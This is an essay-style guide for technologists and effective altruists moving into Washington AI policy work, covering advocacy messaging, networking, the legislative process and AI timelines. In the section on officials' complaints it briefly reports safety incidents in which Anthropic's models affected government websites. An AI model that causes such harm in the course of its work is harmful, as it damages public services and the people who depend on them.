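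Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that other advocates avoid mentioning extinction because it's easier not to. A critic replied in the essay's discussion that signatures and briefings don't prove ControlAI's approach works, and that he wanted to see many lawmakers make AI takeover one of their core issues. At least one lawmaker has gone beyond signing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, though bills of this kind very rarely become law.

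It is also unclear how well the results carry over to Washington. García Martínez mostly briefed lawmakers themselves, and only 14 of her 140 introductory meetings were with staff alone, while Wasil met almost entirely with staff. By lgonza's count, ControlAI has briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but the assessment gives no figure for how many took a public position.

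Extinction may also be the wrong opening topic with voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case, though it acknowledges ControlAI's success with parliamentarians. Both are about building public pressure, whereas a visitor to a staffer's office has time to explain the danger and can answer questions.

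### Officials' complaints about AI executives

Washington has heard many warnings about AI since Wasil's trip, and some officials are tired of them. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, an Axios article from October, Curi (2026) reported that lawmakers, Hill staffers and other insiders in both parties wished AI founders would talk less and build their products safely. Lawmakers complained that executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "panic-inducing commentary."

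These complaints are about people who run AI companies. A chief executive who warns that his product may be catastrophic but keeps building it invites suspicion of his motives. A junior staffer or think-tank researcher has no such product to sell. The report is still a useful warning for anyone arriving from one of these companies, because the staffers they meet may assume they are speaking for the company.

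Officials were also annoyed with Anthropic for saying too little. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September but didn't mention safety incidents in which the company's models affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on October 8 and published a blog post on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews.

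### Candour without bluntness

Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve once we separate how politely someone speaks from whether they say what they believe, since a speaker can be courteous and completely frank. Soares says in a footnote that by courage he means naming the real problem plainly, and that this is compatible with telling a senator he needn't agree. By his standard, someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger is being cowardly if he talks only about terrorists and bioweapons, even if he does so forcefully.

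Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but objected to Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious. If a claim isn't obvious to the listener, acting as though it is makes her wonder whether the speaker thinks she's an idiot. He would state his concerns plainly while signalling which ones he expects her to find surprising.

García Martínez also adapts her delivery. If she just says that AI poses an extinction risk, lawmakers ask how, and she has to prove it on her own authority. So she starts with the 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. Lawmakers read the names, and she explains what worries these people. She doesn't change the claim for different parties, because people talk to each other and would stop trusting her. After a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" she also learned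 to offer a next step early.

A fellow inside a congressional office has less freedom than these advocates. She can tell her supervisor frankly that a bill won't work, but outsiders she meets with will take her words as the member's.

The following message is an invented illustration. An outside advocate might say to a staffer:

> "If anyone builds superintelligence, we're probably all going to die. Your boss's reporting bill is a joke, and anybody who has read the research knows it."

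She could make the same claims this way:

> "I think that if any company builds AI far more capable than people, it will probably kill all of us. Plenty of researchers put the odds lower than I do, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Americans would be in danger whichever country built it. Your office's bill would make companies report on their safety tests. I don't think that's enough, because a company could report every test result and still build AI that capable. This page has draft language that would prohibit building it. Could I go through it with whoever handles the bill?"

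In the second version, the advocate still says that everyone will probably die and that the bill won't prevent it. But she has removed the insult and given the staffer a reason for the criticism, a text to react to and room to disagree. If she had said only that AI might help terrorists and that reporting was a good first step, she would have dropped her claim. An advocate who thinks the risk is one in four should say so. The message should also be short enough to remember, because the staffer will probably have to repeat it to the legislative director without the advocate there.

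## How are working relationships built, and how long does policy work take?

According to 80,000 Hours, members of Congress and officials rely heavily on people they trust to help them form a view, and they often settle things in informal conversations rather than through formal procedures. When a staffer passes an advocate's argument up to the legislative director, the director will probably want to know who it came from. An engineer may be right about a technical question and still have no influence because nobody in the office knew to ask her.

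80,000 Hours thinks reputation and relationships often matter more on the Hill than a job title, because a staffer needs other offices, committees, lobbyists and advocates to get anything passed. It also helps to know which staffers are good. Thomas Hochman, who moved to Washington straight from college and works at a technology think tank, describes his first year in the city in the Foundation for American Innovation's *One Year in DC* (2025). He found that some staffers who like an idea will look for the right cosponsors and work out where it fits in the legislative process, while others have no idea what is going on. You can learn which are which from people who have worked with them, but not from a staff directory.

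Trust also gets people hired. Offices tell the people they like about openings, and a junior researcher at a think tank may follow her boss into a new administration. This favours people who already have contacts, and most newcomers from the Bay Area have few.

### A coffee chat, step by step

People usually make contacts through coffee chats, which are short one-to-one conversations, often with near strangers, to get advice and form a professional tie. Someone trying to enter a new area of Washington policy work may well have 20 to 30 of them, according to 80,000 Hours. *How to make the most of your summer in DC* (Gordon, 2026) gives the clearest instructions for these chats, though it tells interns to do their assigned work well first.

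Gordon advises interns to set aside an hour early in the summer to decide what they want from it. If an intern tells people she hopes to stay on the Hill as a press assistant, one of them may remember her when a job comes up, but there isn't much anyone can do if she only says she's interested in policy.

Then she chooses whom to ask. Her own office comes first, because colleagues already expect the request. The communications director may have a friend at the think tank she likes, and if she asks early, he has time to think of ways to help. After that, she can try alumni of her university, people from her home state and people who work on her subject. Gordon especially recommends people in jobs she might hold in two or three years, since their advice will be the most up to date. He thinks large networking events are useful mainly for finding people to invite to coffee afterwards. (His numerical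 comparison of the two is a joke, and I know of no real one.)

The request should mention the connection and explain why she wants this person's view in particular. Here is an invented example:

> "I'm a machine-learning engineer from San Jose, and last month I started a fellowship with a House committee. We met briefly at Tuesday's panel on chip exports. You moved from a research lab to the Commerce Department, and I'm trying to decide whether to look for agency jobs next year. Could I buy you a coffee near your office, or call you for 20 minutes, in the next two weeks?"

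Before they meet, she reads what is public about the other person, so that she doesn't waste the time on things she could have found on LinkedIn. She brings a few questions and a brief account of her background and aims. She also asks whether there is anyone else she should talk to about the subject, which Gordon thinks may be the most important question. Most people name at least one person. If they offer an introduction, she follows it up. When someone later asks her for advice, which may happen sooner than she expects, she helps them in turn.

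Some engineers will find this uncomfortably calculating. Gordon says Washington has a culture of passing help on to the next person, and that he has never met anyone who minded talking to interns. People who do mind may just ignore the email, so he would be unlikely to hear from them. But Ly, the TechCongress intern, also found almost everyone she approached happy to talk, and Akash Wasil got dozens of meetings with staffers from a mass email.

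Working with people is another way to become known. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) suggests offering to help others with their projects. This may suit an engineer who dislikes small talk, since she can offer to check the technical claims in a colleague's memo.

### Meeting people outside one's own circle

In her guide for TechCongress, Ly tells technologists to reach across political lines. Some of her most insightful conversations were with people whose backgrounds were very different from hers. During her internship, she went to a Capitol Hill panel on government IT hosted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. She also went to the launch of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, which a Berkeley rationalist would probably have attended without encouragement.

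Newcomers from EA can easily end up knowing only each other. Washington's EA community is welcoming, and many of its members live in the same couple of neighbourhoods. Someone could have dinner with a different AI policy specialist every week and never meet a Republican committee staffer, or anyone who thinks extinction risk is a distraction. She would have little idea how a proposal will sound to the lawmakers voting on it. 80,000 Hours also warns that some credentials technology policy people recognise carry less weight in the rest of the city.

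Someone who knows people in both parties may still be unable to work for both. According to 80,000 Hours, past ties to one party, including donations, can effectively lock a person out of many jobs with the other.

### Why few bills pass

Even a well-connected staffer will see most bills fail. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) gives these figures for January to August 2026:

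| Stage | Senate bills | House bills |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1,804 | 3,265 |
| Reported by a committee of their own chamber | 150 | 323 |
| Passed by their own chamber | 77 | 291 |
| Passed by the other chamber | 21 | 20 |
| Became public law | 17 | 17 |

Some bills in the lower rows date from 2025, so the table doesn't follow a single group of bills throughout, but it shows where bills get stuck. Most never leave committee. The committee's chair largely decides which bills it discusses, and many die because no member made them a priority. Party leaders then choose what reaches the floor, and a bill with majority support can wait months or years if it doesn't fit their plans. If a bill passes one chamber, the other may ignore it.

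The number of laws signed understates how much Congress enacts. The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025), an opinion piece from the legislation tracker GovTrack, counts 61 laws signed in 2025 but 196 bills enacted, because Congress folded many bills into larger ones. The annual defence bill alone included 40, one of them on police first aid kits. The number of laws fell from 504 in the 2003–04 Congress to 274 in the 2023–24 Congress, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, but GovTrack says laws have been getting longer for decades.

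An AI proposal has its best chance as part of a bill that Congress has to pass. Its supporters need to know the people putting that bill together. They should also expect changes, since 80,000 Hours warns that good ideas often get diluted, delayed or dropped.

An early-career TechCongress fellow who starts in January 2027 and leaves in October will see less than half of one Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when that Congress ends has to start again. Whether a bill she worked on became law is therefore a poor measure of her year.

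### First jobs and frequent moves

Her first permanent job may have little to do with AI. 80,000 Hours says this is true of most entry-level policy roles, but recommends them anyway for what it calls career capital, the knowledge, contacts and credibility that lead to better jobs. Washington employers prize Hill experience, and often value three years there more than three years at a think tank.

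80,000 Hours generally advises against junior civil service jobs as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time.

People also change jobs often, and not always by choice. When a member of Congress loses an election or retires, the whole office has to find other work. A new president replaces the political appointees, some of whom go to think tanks and wait for their party to return to power. Bay Area engineers are used to colleagues changing companies, but may not be used to elections forcing those changes. Frequent moves help people who keep in touch, since a friend from a House office may be at the Commerce Department two years later. They are also tiring, and 80,000 Hours lists having to keep rebuilding relationships with new colleagues and bosses as one reason government work leads to burnout.

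### Hochman's first year

A newcomer can sometimes get results much faster. Hochman spent the summer and early autumn of 2024 calling state environmental departments to ask how they used flexible permits, which let a plant make some changes without applying for a new permit each time. He found the work soul-destroying, but by his account it led to an executive order, a law and several other bills. His colleague Lars Schönander has had similar success tracking foreign influence over critical infrastructure by sending hundreds, perhaps thousands, of public records requests to state and local governments.

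Hochman thinks there is no efficient market for policy. In his experience, a huge problem can have nobody working on it even when many people are working on a marginal one. An engineer might therefore be wrong to assume that important information has already been collected. He also thinks many think tanks put too much effort into panels and should spend more of it meeting with congressional staff.

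Hochman's timing was lucky. Within months of his arrival, Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and he writes in his post that ideas he cared about suddenly had a chance to advance. He had already made his calls, so he had the facts ready. It is his own judgement that the calls led to the order and the law, and people whose calls led nowhere are less likely to write about them. Still, this is a better model for a newcomer than waiting two years for a good assignment, because the work required little seniority and few other people would have wanted to do it.

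### Patience and AI timelines

Some newcomers doubt that they have time to be patient, because their AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, are too short for a conventional career. The best-known measurements relevant to these forecasts come from METR, which tests AI models and estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

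If that rate held through the two-year Congress that begins in January 2027, there would be nearly seven doublings:

2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 102

Time horizons would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to roughly 2,700, or more than a year of full-time work. A bill that took the whole Congress to pass might be badly out of date by the time the president signed it. 80,000 Hours describes this happening with opioids. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly dealt with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl kept pushing deaths up through 2022.

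The doubling rate looks fairly solid as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

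It is less certain that the tests reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate AI's horizons on real work would catch up in a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. If he is right, AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the tests, and a newcomer has more time than the hundredfold figure suggests.

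The case for investing in a long policy career is that nobody knows when an issue will suddenly matter, a moment 80,000 Hours calls a policy window. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years, and someone who switched fields that month was probably too late. Similarly, someone who skips the slow preparation because she expects transformative AI in 2028 will be badly placed if it comes in 2038.

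The argument for going where one can act now is that an opportunity may come before the preparation is finished. An American PhD can take six years or more, and 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. The pandemic also supports this argument, since some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly.

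80,000 Hours tries to accommodate both. It recommends that people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years work on AI sooner while still building contacts and skills. It thinks some investment in a career is often still worthwhile unless someone is highly confident that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work) is fairly likely by 2027 or earlier. The guide first appeared in November 2025, and as of December 2026, anyone who holds that view has little time left to prepare.

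For most newcomers, both cases favor skipping the doctorate, getting into an office through a fellowship or junior job, and starting to meet people. They conflict over offers such as a legislative correspondent job with a member who does nothing on AI. Someone who expects the main decisions in the 2030s should probably take it. Someone who expects them in 2028 would do better at a think tank that already works on AI, even on a six-month placement, because she can't count on moving to a more relevant job in time. She would still need the coffee chats, since officials in a crisis are likely to call people they already know.

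### Leaving, staying and visiting first

Some people wait years and never get the job they want. One writer moved from the Pacific Northwest for a master's degree in biodefense and stayed in the Washington area for seven years, hoping for a steady job in biosecurity policy. The writer found plenty of contract research, some of it fascinating, but never a steady job. The writer then moved to rural California for love, at a time when the prospects for public health jobs under the new administration were poor and strong AI made long-term plans seem less sensible.

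At the going-away party, a friend suggested that the writer hadn't come across as a serious professional, partly for being a little awkward and gender-nonconforming. The writer was angry at the idea but unsure whether it was true. Nobody had said it before, and the writer regretted never really asking professors or colleagues what was going wrong. An employer who marks people down for such things is unlikely to tell them. The writer warns against drawing advice from this one story, but it fits the pattern of unspoken norms in Washington.

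A commenter on Wasil's account of his meetings went to Washington in 2018, did badly, and blames a lack of social skill. The commenter says people considering AI policy work should visit before moving and let people there judge their personality, because the standard may be much higher or much lower than they expect. The commenter also thinks the city makes people fatalistic, that nearly everyone there believes destructive competition is inevitable, and that anyone who admits to hoping otherwise permanently loses standing. The commenter is over 90% confident that several years in this environment has intense psychological effects on people in AI safety, but offers no evidence beyond personal experience.

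An EA who likes living in Washington describes it very differently from the commenter, in a post about selfish reasons to move there. The author finds colleagues outside EA ambitious and excited about their work, and likes the beautiful parks, the free museums, and wearing a suit all the time. The author attributes about 90% of the appeal to the EA community, which also shows how easily a newcomer could settle for knowing only other EAs. The author admits that people who choose Washington may be more outgoing than most EAs, which would help explain why the commenter's experience was so different.

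In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* (2025), someone with four years in US AI policy asks whether to stay in government during the upheaval of early 2025. The adviser leans towards staying, because the government has few staff who deeply understand AI and its risks and may soon have fewer, but also advises them to guard against burnout.

Both the commenter and the contented EA recommend a visit, which costs much less than a move. In a week, an engineer could attend a committee hearing, have several coffee chats and see whether she looks forward to more of them. She should also ask one or two people she meets how she comes across, and make it easy for them to give an unflattering answer.
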